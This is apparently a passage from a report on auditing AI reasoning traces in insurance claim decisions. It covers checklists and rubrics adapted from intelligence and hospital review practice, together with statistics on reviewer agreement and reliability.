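Confidence can mislead in a less obvious way. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (*Filtered Reasoning Score*, 2026) tested whether a model's most confident traces are also its best reasoned. They had nine small and medium-sized open models solve each mathematics, science and common-sense problem 16 times. They estimated each trace's confidence from the probabilities the model gave its least certain words, and an AI judge scored the reasoning.

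The effect of selecting more confident traces depended on the model. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the average score rose from 85.7 out of 100 for the most confident half of the traces to 88.5 for the most confident tenth. For Phi-4-Reasoning, it fell from 81.5 to 69.7. Many of that model's most confident traces gave a short, correct solution and then repeated the same text over and over. Repeated text is easy to predict, so it raised the measured confidence.

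A claims reviewer normally sees only how confident the wording is. Cautious wording is a merit only where the evidence is doubtful. If a model writes "probably" in every sentence, the reviewer can't tell from the wording which facts to check.

### Directive 203 and a rubric for model traces

For almost twenty years, intelligence analysts have used written criteria for reasoning. The current version for all US intelligence agencies is *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). *Benchmarking Best Practices* (Bishop, 2024) traces the standards to a law that Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Analysts know the nine standards by one-word names: sourcing, uncertainty, distinguishing, alternatives, relevance, logic,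 consistency, accuracy and visual.

"Distinguishing" means separating information from assumptions and judgements. The directive defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument, and judgements as conclusions based on information, analysis and assumptions. When an argument depends on an assumption, analysts should state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong. The home-care model relied on an unstated assumption that the policy pays only for unmet needs. A reviewer who knew the policy would have seen the error at once if the assumption had been written down.

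The directive assigns probability ranges to words that express likelihood. "Likely", for example, means 55 to 80 per cent, and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 per cent. Analysts may also state how much confidence they have in the basis for a judgement. This is different from likelihood, since an analyst can be highly confident that an event is unlikely. Analysts may not state both in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them.

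Pathak and colleagues' judge used a much shorter set, adapted from Lee and Hockenmaier. It scored each trace from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

- Faithfulness, which here means that the reasoning is consistent and free of unjustified leaps. It has nothing to do with whether the trace reflects how the model reached its answer.
- Coherence, meaning that the steps flow smoothly from one to the next.
- Utility, meaning that each step helps to solve the problem and the calculations are correct.
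- Factuality, meaning that the statements are accurate and grounded in the problem.

Neither set covers all seven qualities.

| Quality | ODNI | Pathak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| True premises | Sourcing, distinguishing | Factuality |
| Valid steps | Logic | Faithfulness, coherence, utility |
| Relevance | Logic, in part ("relevance" means usefulness to the reader) | Utility |
| Sufficient evidence | Sourcing, logic | Factuality, in part |
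| Alternatives considered | Alternatives | None |
| Stated uncertainty | Uncertainty | None |
| Authorised rule applied | None | None |

Each set leaves out criteria that its original task didn't need. A school mathematics problem contains all the facts and has one answer, so a model solving it has little need to weigh alternatives or state doubts. Intelligence analysts rarely have all the facts, but neither they nor the models solving mathematics problems are deciding a case under somebody else's rule. An organisation that decides claims or applications can borrow most of its criteria from these two sets, but it has to write its own criterion about the authorised rule.

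Three of the four dimensions also overlap heavily. Across 54 combinations of model and test, the scores for faithfulness, coherence and utility had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with one another. Factuality was less closely related to them, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.61. A judge who scores faithfulness, coherence and utility separately is probably recording much the same impression three times, although these are correlations between averages and the dimensions may differ more in single traces.

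Pathak and colleagues calculate the overall score by subtracting 1 from each of the four scores, dividing by 4, and averaging the results, which gives a number from 0 to 1. One of the repetitive Phi-4-Reasoning traces got 2 for faithfulness, coherence and utility and 5 for factuality, so its overall score was (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 1) ÷ 4, or about 0.44. A smooth, consistent trace built on an invented fact could get 5, 5, 5 and 1, for a score of 0.75. It would score higher even though a claim could be decided on the invented fact, while repetition only wastes the reader's time.

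The rubric can penalise good habits too. One model, asked for the greatest common factor of 6,432 and 132, first got 4, then got 12 by a different method, noted the conflict and confirmed 12 by a third. The judge gave it 2 on every dimension. Rewarding efficiency is reasonable when comparing models, but someone reviewing a decision should care more that the model corrected its own mistake. The judge also had the correct answers, so its scores partly reflect whether the models' answers were right.

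### Checklists, rubrics and expert judgement

Reviewers can judge reasoning in three ways. A checklist turns the criteria into separate questions, each answered yes, no or cannot tell. A rubric describes levels of quality for each criterion, and the reviewer picks a level. In holistic judgement, an expert reads the whole case and gives one verdict without fixed criteria.

A checklist shows exactly what went wrong, and people with modest training can use it. But it misses whatever its writers didn't think to ask, and a trivial fault gets the same "no" as a serious one. With a rubric, reviewers can record that reasoning was adequate but thin, though they will argue over where "fair" ends and "good" begins. An expert giving an overall verdict can consider an unusual fact that the writers of a checklist or rubric didn't anticipate. However, nobody else can see how the expert reached the verdict,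 which is a problem in a process meant to examine unexplained decisions.

The best checklist or rubric depends partly on who is using it. ODNI has an unpublished rubric for Directive 203. Van Gelder, whose research group has tested the rubric, describes it in detail. Raters score each standard from Poor (0) to Excellent (3) and explain their scores in comments. Van Gelder thinks the 26 pages of guidance are too little for novices, who would need a textbook on argument to apply some of the standards, and too much for experts, who can go straight to the weak point.

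Two studies of medical training disagree on whether checklists work better than overall ratings. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* compared three ways of scoring about 144 trainees. Checklist scores were unreliable and had no clear relation to results on a knowledge test (a correlation of 0.14), while an overall performance rating had a slightly stronger correlation (0.27). *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* tested 45 physicians performing heart scans and found the checklist more reliable than an overall rating and more useful for feedback. However, that checklist had five levels for each item, which makes it closer to a rubric. Both studies assessed practical skills, so they are only indirect evidence about reading an AI's reasoning trace.

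Organisations can also turn a rubric into a checklist. Bishop describes how editors at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency did this with the ODNI rubric, using the checklist to label their corrections so that an analyst could see which standard each one served. He presents the practice as promising but gives no figures on whether it improved the analysis.

### Structured judgement in hospitals

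Hospitals reviewing the care of past patients have had to choose between these instruments. Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues (2013), in *A structured judgement method to enhance mortality case note review*, consider fixed criteria useful for large audits and for screening case notes. They think clinical judgement probably captures the detail of good and bad care better, but critics have found that unstructured judgement varies too much between reviewers.

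Their method still relies on a physician's judgement but standardises how it is recorded. The physician reads the notes and assesses three phases separately (admission, initial management and later management), then the care as a whole. For each, the physician writes a short comment and gives a score from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 6 (excellent). Training encourages physicians to make their judgements explicit. For example, "No ABGs", meaning that staff hadn't tested the patient's blood gases, only implies a criticism, while "pitiful dose of frusemide" states one.

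After a day's training, forty physicians used the method to review 1,566 sets of case notes from 20 English hospitals. Hutchinson and colleagues then analysed the comments on the 119 patients who had died in hospital, and classed 83 per cent of those comments as explicit judgements. The comments were also consistent with the overall scores. Negative comments outnumbered positive ones by nearly four to one where the score was 1, and positive comments outnumbered negative ones by 21 to one where it was 6.

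The comments can also reveal a score that doesn't match the reviewer's assessment. One physician gave a patient's care an overall score of 3, which on this scale means that the shortcoming had no potential to harm the patient. But the same physician had written that earlier intensive care and another drug "may have changed outcome", which points to a score of 1 under the scale's wording.

The study shows that busy experts can give reasons in a form that others can check. It doesn't establish that their judgements were right, because the physicians were volunteers assessing their own hospitals and only one of them read each set of notes.

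The home-care insurer could use both approaches. A fixed checklist would suit a monthly audit of several hundred claims. For a few difficult claims, an experienced claims officer could score and comment on each phase of the decision: finding the facts, applying the policy and explaining the result to the claimant.

### What happened to the surgical checklist

The best-known checklist in medicine is the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical safety checklist, which prompts the operating team to confirm details aloud, such as the patient's identity and allergies. In *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) introduced it in eight hospitals around the world and compared 3,733 patients treated before its introduction with 3,955 treated after. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share of patients with complications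 fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent.

Ontario's hospitals adopted surgical checklists between 2008 and 2010, as the province prepared to publish how often each hospital used them. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after adoption. The death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, and chance could explain both changes. Unplanned returns to the operating theatre fell significantly, from 1.94 to 1.78 per cent, but two rare complications became more common. The results are compatible with a fall of up to a fifth in the odds of death, but not with the near halving of deaths in the first study.

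The Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations from mid-2010. Urbach and colleagues suspect that staff often didn't follow it properly, because the province hadn't required team training. They also point out that the first study had no control group and that its hospitals knew researchers were watching. Some people who had promoted the checklist in Canada attacked the Ontario study's methods and conclusions in a commentary published by Longwoods. *Safety of surgery* reviewed the pooled analyses and found that they agree on a benefit but rest mostly on observational studies. It rated confidence in them as critically low.

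Two studies of operating theatres support the suspicion about how checklists are used. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared video of 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital with the electronic records. Staff had completed 89 per cent of the checklist items according to the records, but 47 per cent according to the video. Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014), in *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, interviewed 51 Canadian surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses, many of whom described the same habit of recording checks that had not been done. One surgeon said that nurses tend to mark the list complete because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation had gone ahead.

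A surgical team uses its checklist before anything has gone wrong, whereas a reviewer reads a decision afterwards, so the effects on patients don't carry over. Reviewers will probably still make false ticks, though, because nobody films them and a claims reviewer with 40 files to finish by Friday has as much reason to tick "yes" as a nurse with a patient waiting.

### How to write the items

Each item should contain one question. One item in Galdon Clavell's *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2023), written for the European Data Protection Board, covers whether the documentation gives an AI component's name or code, its version and its creation date. An auditor who finds a name but no date can't answer yes or no. The research checklist in *Position: AI Reasoning Requires Process Validity* has the same problem in an item that covers how a system's state is defined, recorded and retrieved. Splitting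 such items makes the list longer, so the writer has to decide which parts matter enough to keep.

The reviewer must be able to answer each question from the record. For example, two people can look up the answer to "Does the trace mention every need that the nurse recorded?", but no document contains the answer to "Did the model consider the evidence fairly?"

For every answer, including "yes", the reviewer should copy out the passage that supports it. If the question compares the trace with the file or policy, the reviewer should copy a passage from each. Copying takes longer than ticking a box, but it is much harder to do without reading, and a second reviewer can check it in seconds. Galdon Clavell's form similarly requires the auditor to link to each key document or justify its absence.

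Reviewers also need "cannot tell" as an answer. Without it, they have to guess whenever the record is incomplete, and readers can't distinguish those guesses from findings. Galdon Clavell's form offers "not applicable", but that answer is for questions that don't arise. Repeated "cannot tell" answers to the same item mean the organisation needs to store information it isn't storing.

Finally, the organisation should decide in advance which failures a high total score cannot offset. Van Gelder illustrates the problem with the Directive 203 rubric, in which eight of the nine standards carry up to 3 points each. A report with hopeless logic but full marks on everything else would get 21 out of 24. Multiplying the scores would reduce that report to zero, but it would do the same to a well-argued report without a chart. Van Gelder prefers his colleague Mark Burgman's suggestion to set rules, such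 as one that no report can be rated excellent overall unless its logic is excellent. Hutchinson and colleagues also warn against averaging scores across the phases of care, and describe a patient whose care was excellent until moments before death.

### A checklist for the home-care claim

The ten items below apply these rules to the insurer's decisions. A "no" to any of the four critical items means that the recorded reasons don't support the decision, whatever the other answers are. The answers shown are for the refused claim and assume that the record includes the full trace and a copy of the policy but not the policy's date.

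| Item | Answer | Passage or reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was the policy wording that the model opened in force on the date of the claim? (critical) | Cannot tell | The copy has no date |
| 2. Does the trace state the policy's conditions correctly? (critical) | Yes | "at least two of the five activities, expected to last 90 days or more" |
| 3. Do the facts in the trace match the file? | Yes | "she manages the toilet alone with a rail", as in the nurse's assessment |
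| 4. Does the trace reach a finding on all five activities? | Yes | Bathing counts; dressing, eating, the toilet and moving don't |
| 5. Does the finding on duration rest on a doctor's estimate? | Yes | "The doctor's letter gives four months" |
| 6. Does the trace judge every activity by the policy's test alone? (critical) | No | Trace: "so this need is already covered". Policy: needs physical help from another person |
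| 7. Does the trace address the evidence against its decision? | Yes | "Her daughter lifts her from bed to chair every morning and evening" |
| 8. Is the trace no more certain than the file? | Yes | It attributes the four months to the doctor and doesn't present them as fact |
| 9. Does the count match the findings? | Yes | "That leaves one activity" |
| 10. Does the decision follow from the count and the duration? (critical) | Yes | "below the threshold of two, so the claim should be refused" |

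The trace scores eight out of ten, so it would have passed if the insurer had added up the answers and set the pass mark at 75 per cent. Under the rule for critical items, it fails on item 6, and the two passages side by side show why. The reviewer can resolve item 1 by asking the legal department when the wording took effect.

If the doctor had expected a recovery within six weeks, and the trace had also listed that as a reason for refusing the claim, the answer to item 6 would still be "no". But "The recorded reasons don't support the decision" would then be too strong, because the expected recovery time alone would support the refusal. The insurer therefore also needs to instruct reviewers to state, for critical items, whether the decision would stand without the faulty step.

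The checklist gives a very different result for the reasoning summary "Confirmed the expected duration, then counted the activities and found one of the required two". Only item 10 gets a "yes". The other nine get "cannot tell", because the summary omits the model's statement of the policy, the facts and the findings. On a form with only "yes" and "no", a hurried reviewer could easily have written ten yeses.

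Writing a list that catches a known error is easy. Item 6 doesn't mention relatives, so it should also catch a model that refuses help with bathing because the claimant could afford a carer. But the insurer would have to try the list on claims with other known errors before relying on it.

### Can a trace pass by looking right?

Critics say checklists reward the form of good reasoning over its substance. Raters who tried the Directive 203 rubric in a study by van Gelder's group said much the same. A tired rater can give a report credit for separating assumptions from facts somewhere without working out whether it found the assumptions that matter.

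Item 7 has this weakness. The correct answer is "yes" because the trace addresses the evidence against refusing the claim, even though it dismisses that evidence for a bad reason. If the insurer instructed its model to include a sentence on contrary evidence in every trace, the answer to item 7 would always be "yes" and would give reviewers no information. Item 6 is harder to satisfy with good form alone, because the reviewer has to compare the trace with the policy. A checklist should rely mainly on items like item 6 and treat items that can be answered from the trace alone as secondary.

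The insurer can also end the form with an open question: "Is anything wrong with this reasoning that no item covers?" Experienced reviewers can use it to record the overall judgement that the rest of the form leaves out. If reviewers keep reporting the same problem, the insurer should add an item for it.

Van Gelder suggests a more radical change, in which reviewers assume the reasoning is sound and look only for specific problems. Experts would work faster because they wouldn't have to confirm every strength. However, a form that lists no problems could mean either that the reasoning was good or that the reviewer didn't look hard. The insurer could test its reviewers by mixing in a few claims with well-written but faulty reasoning and counting how many they catch.

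### When experts accept several answers

The daughter's lifting is an easy case because the policy rules out the model's reading. Suppose instead that a claimant can dress herself only if her husband stands beside her and steadies her elbow. One claims officer might call that physical help and another supervision, and both could defend their view from the policy's wording. The answer to a checklist item such as "Is the finding on dressing correct?" would then depend mostly on which officer did the review.

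Experienced reviewers can score the same case differently. Hutchinson and colleagues measured an intraclass correlation of 0.52 when two or three physicians separately scored the same case notes using structured judgement. This means that only about half of the variation in scores came from differences between the cases. Some of the rest was presumably carelessness, but some may have been reasonable disagreement about what good care is.

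For such questions, reviewers should check as one item whether the policy's wording allows the model's interpretation, and can check as a second whether the trace includes that interpretation explicitly. A reviewer who would have decided differently, but can't call the interpretation wrong, should answer "yes" to the first item and record the disagreement in a comment.

The insurer also has to treat similar claimants alike, so a defensible reading isn't enough if the model switches between readings from one claim to the next. On consistency, Directive 203 requires analysts to explain how a major judgement differs from earlier ones and to bring significant differences between agencies to the reader's attention. A reviewer with a single file can't check consistency, but the insurer can search its records for other claims in which someone steadies the claimant. If the model has used both readings,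 or reviewers keep commenting on the same phrase, the insurer should define "physical help" in the policy.

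## How far reviewers agree, and how many are needed

A checklist or rubric is of little use if the result depends on who fills it in. The home-care insurer can test this by having two reviewers assess the same claims separately, then comparing their answers. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of claims on which both give the same answer. It can mislead because it will be high whenever both reviewers pass nearly every claim, even if neither has read the files.

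### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa measures how far two reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the reviewers would agree if each flagged as many cases as they actually did but chose them at random. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

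Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 decisions and flag 5 each, but never the same ones.

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| First reviewer passes | 5 | 90 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Suppose two reviewers each flag five decisions out of 100, and none of their flags match. They agree on the other 90 decisions. By chance, both would flag a decision 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of the time and both would pass it 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 per cent of the time, so chance agreement is 90.5 per cent. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. Kappa describes their agreement better than the raw 90 per cent does, since each reviewer passed every decision that the other flagged. If three of their five flags had matched, raw agreement would have been 96 per cent and kappa 0.58.

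Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Long Listening Thoughts*, generated reasoning traces to train a model that answers questions about sound recordings. Twelve graduate students reviewed 96 pairs of traces, with two students on each pair. When asked whether the reasoning was valid, the two students gave the same answer 94 per cent of the time, but kappa was −0.03.

Kim and colleagues blame the rarity of invalid traces and rely on the raw agreement instead. But students who each pass about 97 per cent of traces would agree roughly 94 per cent of the time by chance, so the raw agreement is no evidence that they could recognise invalid reasoning, and the sample contained too few invalid traces to show that they couldn't.

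Specific agreement, the share of all flags that the other reviewer also raised, is a more useful measure when flaws are rare. The students also looked for traces that mentioned sounds nobody could hear in the recording. Both flagged 5 per cent of the traces, and only one flagged a further 21 per cent. Specific agreement was therefore (2 × 5) ÷ (2 × 5 + 21), or 32 per cent, although raw agreement was 79 per cent.

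Reviewers can do much better than this even when flaws are rare. In *TimeOmni-o1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two doctoral students separately review 1,000 reasoning traces about series of measurements, such as electricity demand. They report only percentages, but the counts can be calculated from them.

| | Second reviewer fails the trace | Second reviewer passes it |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer fails the trace | 38 | 18 |
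| First reviewer passes it | 16 | 928 |

Raw agreement was 96.6 per cent, not much higher than in the other study, but kappa works out at 0.67 and specific agreement at 69 per cent. The instructions may explain part of the difference. Reviewers could fail a trace only for a definite defect, such as a statement that conflicted with the data, and they had a card for each trace with the relevant figures recalculated from the raw data.

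Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common flaws are. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80 per cent of flawed decisions and pass 95 per cent of sound ones, and make their mistakes independently. If half the decisions are flawed, their kappa is 0.58. If 5 per cent are flawed, it is 0.33, and if 2 per cent are, it is 0.18, although the reviewers are just as skilled. An insurer that tests its reviewers on a batch with many known errors will therefore get a higher kappa than in daily work. It should record all four counts so that anyone can calculate the other measures.

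### Intraclass correlation

Kappa in this form suits yes-or-no answers. For scores, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation that comes from the cases and not from the reviewers. Here two reviewers have each given the reasoning in three claims a score out of 10.

| Claim | First reviewer | Second reviewer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 4 |
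| B | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Average | 5 | 7 | 6 |

The reviewers rank the claims identically, but the second scores each claim two points higher. The claims' averages (4, 6 and 8) have a variance of 4, the reviewers' averages (5 and 7) have a variance of 2, and the scores have no other source of variance. The intraclass correlation is therefore 4 ÷ (4 + 2), or 0.67.

Some researchers use a version of the correlation that ignores differences in reviewers' generosity, which would be 1 here. That version is the right one if the insurer only wants to rank its claims. But if the insurer sets a pass mark of 6, claim B fails with the first reviewer and passes with the second, so the insurer needs the version that counts generosity.

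Real scores also vary for other reasons, such as a reviewer's reaction to a particular case or a lapse of attention. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) measured all three sources of variation. Doctors read the notes of patients who had died in hospital and judged, on a five-point scale, whether better care could have prevented the death. In the British part, 22 doctors reviewed the notes of 191 patients, with an average of more than three reviews per patient.

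| Source of variation in the scores | British study | American study |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between cases | 27% | 23% |
| Differences in how harsh the reviewers were | 14% | 17% |
| Everything else | 58% | 60% |

The top row shows the intraclass correlation. It means that about one-quarter of the variation in single British reviews came from differences between cases, and three-quarters was noise. The doctors also gave a percentage from 0 to 100 for each death, but these finer scores were no more reliable.

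Noise can also make failures look more common than they are. In about 9 per cent of the British reviews, the doctor called the death probably or definitely preventable. When Manaseki-Holland and colleagues adjusted for inconsistency between reviewers, the share of deaths in those two categories fell below 1 per cent. If bad cases are rare, many of the worst scores are unusually harsh readings of ordinary cases. An insurer that counted every severe score from a single reviewer as a confirmed failure could overstate its number of failures several times over.

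The intraclass correlation, like kappa, is low when nearly all the cases are alike. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* reports 0.14 for a single physician, but 80 per cent of the ratings in that study were zero, so there was little variation between cases.

### Fifteen raters and 64 intelligence reports

Those doctors gave an overall judgement. The best evidence on a detailed rubric for reasoning comes from a University of Melbourne experiment, which tested the rubric that US intelligence officials use to apply Directive 203. Fifteen raters scored 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. All had, or were studying for, a research degree in the humanities and had marked essays, but none had used the rubric before.

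The fifteen reviewers spent two hours on training. In groups of three, they scored practice reports, compared results and argued until all fifteen agreed on how to apply each criterion. Each reviewer then scored all 64 reports alone, in random order, over four working days. The researchers left out one of the nine standards, consistency with earlier analysis, because the problems were invented and had none.

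For a single rater, the intraclass correlation of the total score was 0.366. Averaging the scores of three raters raised it to 0.608, and averaging all fifteen raised it to 0.897. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor, those from 0.60 to 0.75 are good and those above 0.75 are excellent. Despite the low agreement between single raters, most said afterwards that they were fairly or somewhat confident in their scores.

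One criterion, whether a report made effective use of visual material, accounted for much of the disagreement. The raters found it hard to apply and didn't think it essential to good reasoning. Removing it raised the figure for three raters from 0.608 to 0.759. Keeping it and doubling the number of raters to six would have raised the figure about as much, to 0.768.

The problems gave the raters all the information they needed. Real intelligence reports are harder to assess, but professional assessors have more practice, and nobody knows which difference matters more.

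### How many reviewers a target requires

Averaging several reviewers' scores helps because the differences between cases stay the same while the noise shrinks. With four independent reviewers, the 73 per cent noise in the British hospital scores would count for only a quarter as much, and the reliability would be 27 ÷ (27 + 73/4), or about 0.60. The Spearman-Brown formula expresses this in general:

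R = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here *r* is the reliability of one reviewer, *k* is the number of reviewers, and *R* is the reliability of their average score. With the Melbourne figure for one rater as *r*, the formula gives values close to those the researchers found for groups.

| Raters | Formula, from 0.366 | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
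| 15 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The match for the group of fifteen is expected, because both figures come from the same variances in the same data. The smaller groups are a slightly better check.

To find how many reviewers a target requires, the formula can be rearranged:

k = R ÷ (1 − R) × (1 − r) ÷ r

For a target of 0.80 with the complete Melbourne rubric, this gives 4 × 0.634 ÷ 0.366 = 6.9, so seven raters.

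| Reliability of one reviewer | Reviewers for 0.80 | Reviewers for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 (British hospital deaths) | 11 | 25 |
| 0.35 (an example from a review of hospital studies) | 8 | 17 |
| 0.366 (Melbourne, complete rubric) | 7 | 16 |
| 0.51 (Melbourne, without the visual criterion) | 4 | 9 |

The second row comes from *Ranking Hospitals Based on Preventable Hospital Death Rates* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2019), a review of 23 studies published since 1985. Kappa for a single review of whether a death was preventable ranged from 0.10 to 0.50. By the paper's calculation, at a kappa of 0.35 a hospital would need 8 to 17 reviews of the same case before it could confidently impose sanctions or change its procedures in response. The formula gives the same numbers for targets of 0.80 and 0.90. Reaching 0.80 would take 36 reviewers at a kappa of 0.10 and 4 at a kappa of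 0.50.

The home-care insurer can't use anywhere near 17 reviewers for each ordinary claim. At 20 minutes each, they would spend almost six hours in total on one refusal. Three reviewers would take an hour, but with the complete Melbourne rubric their average would still be about 40 per cent noise.

The formula also assumes that reviewers make independent errors. If they discuss a claim before scoring it, or all learned the same mistake in training, their scores will be closer together but no more accurate. US intelligence officials have two evaluators score a report separately and then discuss it, and a third check the result. The Melbourne researchers only averaged scores, and they consider it an open question whether discussion would have worked better.

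Published figures don't always fit the formula. The hospital study reports a reliability of 0.14 for one physician and 0.68 for the average of four, but the formula gives 0.39 for four. The 0.14 and 0.68 may come from different versions of the intraclass correlation, which is another reason to state the version.

### Making each reviewer more reliable

Since extra reviewers are expensive, an organisation should first try to make each reviewer more consistent. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, tested whether a short exercise could do this. In their first experiment, 41 postgraduate students had about half an hour to read the Directive 203 rubric and then scored reports without further guidance. The reliability for three raters was 0.294. In the second experiment, 36 other students spent 45 minutes scoring a practice report in groups of two or three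 and agreeing on the result. They then scored new reports alone, and the reliability was 0.612.

The improvement is less certain than it looks. The second experiment used reports on which the first group had disagreed most, and extreme results tend to be less extreme when measured again, even without training. The figure of 0.612 is also based on only ten reports, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.10 to 0.89. The average gap between two raters fell only from 5.4 to 4.1 points.

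The raters became more consistent in judging how reports handled uncertainty and alternative explanations, but not in judging sources, accuracy or logic. Logic is arguably what a reviewer of reasoning most needs to judge, so practice on one report is probably not enough.

Marcoci and colleagues also tried a stricter scoring rule that required a report to reach a minimum level on every criterion to earn a given grade. Among untrained students, the reliability for three raters fell to about zero. After training, it was 0.491, compared with 0.612 for a simple total, though the stricter rule did slightly better for pairs of raters. Under such a rule, one disagreement can change the whole result. The same is true of the insurer's checklist, where a "no" to any critical item decides the verdict. A second reviewer should therefore check the critical items before the insurer acts on them.

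### Agreeing that an answer is wrong, but not why

Reviewers often agree on facts but disagree on explanations. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* found that reviewers of hospital records had good agreement on whether care had harmed a patient, but only fair agreement on whether the harm was preventable.

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) found a much wider gap with AI reasoning. Twelve models solved school mathematics problems in eleven languages. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, then checked each solution for named types of failure. In "compositional collapse", a model identifies a necessary part of the problem but later drops or misuses it, much as the home-care model mentioned the daughter's lifting and then discounted it. In "reasoning drift", the early steps are right but a later error affects the steps that follow.

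Collapse accounted for between 26 and 76 per cent of failures, depending on the order in which the software tested for each type. The software gave each failure only one label, the first that matched, but 50.1 per cent of failures showed evidence of more than one type, nearly always collapse and drift together. Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models when the software tested for it first, but drift was the most common in eleven of them when Beesetty made the software test for drift first.

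The insurer could easily make the same mistake in a monthly report. The error about the daughter fits two categories, wrong rule and irrelevant consideration. If the form allows only one answer, its layout may determine which problem looks more common. Reviewers should be able to mark every category that applies, and the report should give the share of cases in each, even though the shares will add up to more than 100 per cent.

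Beesetty then had native speakers of the eleven languages review 179 of the solutions. They agreed almost perfectly with Claude on whether the final answer was right (kappa = 0.932). For the 142 solutions they considered wrong, they also judged whether the model had noticed something important and then dropped or misused it.

| | Native speaker: collapse | Native speaker: no collapse |
|---|---|---|
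| Claude: collapse | 38 | 56 |
| Claude: no collapse | 14 | 34 |

They agreed on 72 of the 142, or 51 per cent, when chance alone would have produced 46 per cent. Kappa was 0.093.

A low kappa between two reviewers doesn't show which of them is at fault, or whether the category is too vague to apply. To find out, Beesetty asked a second native speaker of each language to judge the same 142 solutions. The two sets of native speakers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.659, but neither set's kappa with Claude exceeded 0.094. People could apply the category fairly consistently, so the problem lay with Claude's review.

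The instructions turned out to be the main cause. Claude had received a broader definition, no example, and an instruction to search every solution for every type of failure. When Beesetty gave the same model the human instructions word for word, its agreement with the second group of people rose from 0.147 to 0.636, close to the agreement between the two human groups. Several things changed at once, so it's unclear which mattered most.

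The human figure has two weaknesses. Both groups saw the same example of collapse, which may have led them to the same narrow reading. The kappa of 0.659 also leaves out 21 solutions that the second group marked "unclear". If those had all been "yes", kappa would have been 0.467. Anyone who reports agreement on a checklist should therefore also report how often reviewers answered "cannot tell".

Disagreements can also point to faults in the material under review. Many came from two problems about spotted puppies. Beesetty found that the Bengali and Chinese translations had left out the words saying that one owner's puppies had spots, so the text supported an answer of 11 per cent instead of the official 89 per cent. Claude had labelled 27 of the 32 solutions marked wrong on these versions as collapse, while the two groups of people did so for only 4 and 8. Most of these solutions were correct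 for the translated text. Removing both problems in every language raised kappa only to 0.180, so the faulty translations don't explain the low agreement. Still, if the insurer's reviewers keep disagreeing about the same few claims, the insurer should check the documents and the wording of the item before blaming them.

### Agreement is not validity

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. If the insurer trained reviewers to assume that a relative's help removes the need for care, they might all pass the refusal of the woman with the broken hip. They would agree perfectly, but their reviews would not be valid, meaning that the reviews would not measure what they are supposed to.

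Low agreement limits validity. Even with a perfect list of criteria, the correlation between a score and any other measure can't be higher than the square root of the score's reliability. That limit is about 0.60 for one Melbourne rater and 0.78 for the average of three.

Marcoci and colleagues identify three assumptions behind the belief that Directive 203 improves intelligence analysis: different people can apply the standards consistently, the standards capture good reasoning, and good reasoning leads to more accurate judgements. Any checklist for AI decisions depends on the same assumptions. The evidence is strongest for the first and weakest for the third.

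There is fairly good evidence that groups can apply the standards consistently, but poor evidence that individuals can. The Melbourne experiment supports averaging the ratings of at least three trained raters, but not relying on a single rater.

There is some evidence that the standards capture good reasoning. Marcoci and colleagues compared the students' scores with overall quality ratings from experts on a research team who knew the problems well. The correlation was 0.293 without the practice exercise and 0.614 with it. But the experts' team was developing the software used to write the reports, and the reports came from the team's own tests. Overall expert ratings are also only a stand-in for the true quality of the reasoning. One Melbourne rater complained that a report could score very well without answering the question, which suggests that the standards miss something important.

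The directive also requires analysts to use techniques that reveal and reduce bias, but there is little research on these techniques. Marcoci and colleagues cite a review of twelve of them that found credible studies of only three and consistent evidence of a benefit for one.

Neither experiment tested whether better reasoning, by these standards, leads to more accurate judgements. The agencies assume that it does, which the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers called a "massive institutional bet". This assumption is hard to test, partly because analysts often avoid giving numerical probabilities.

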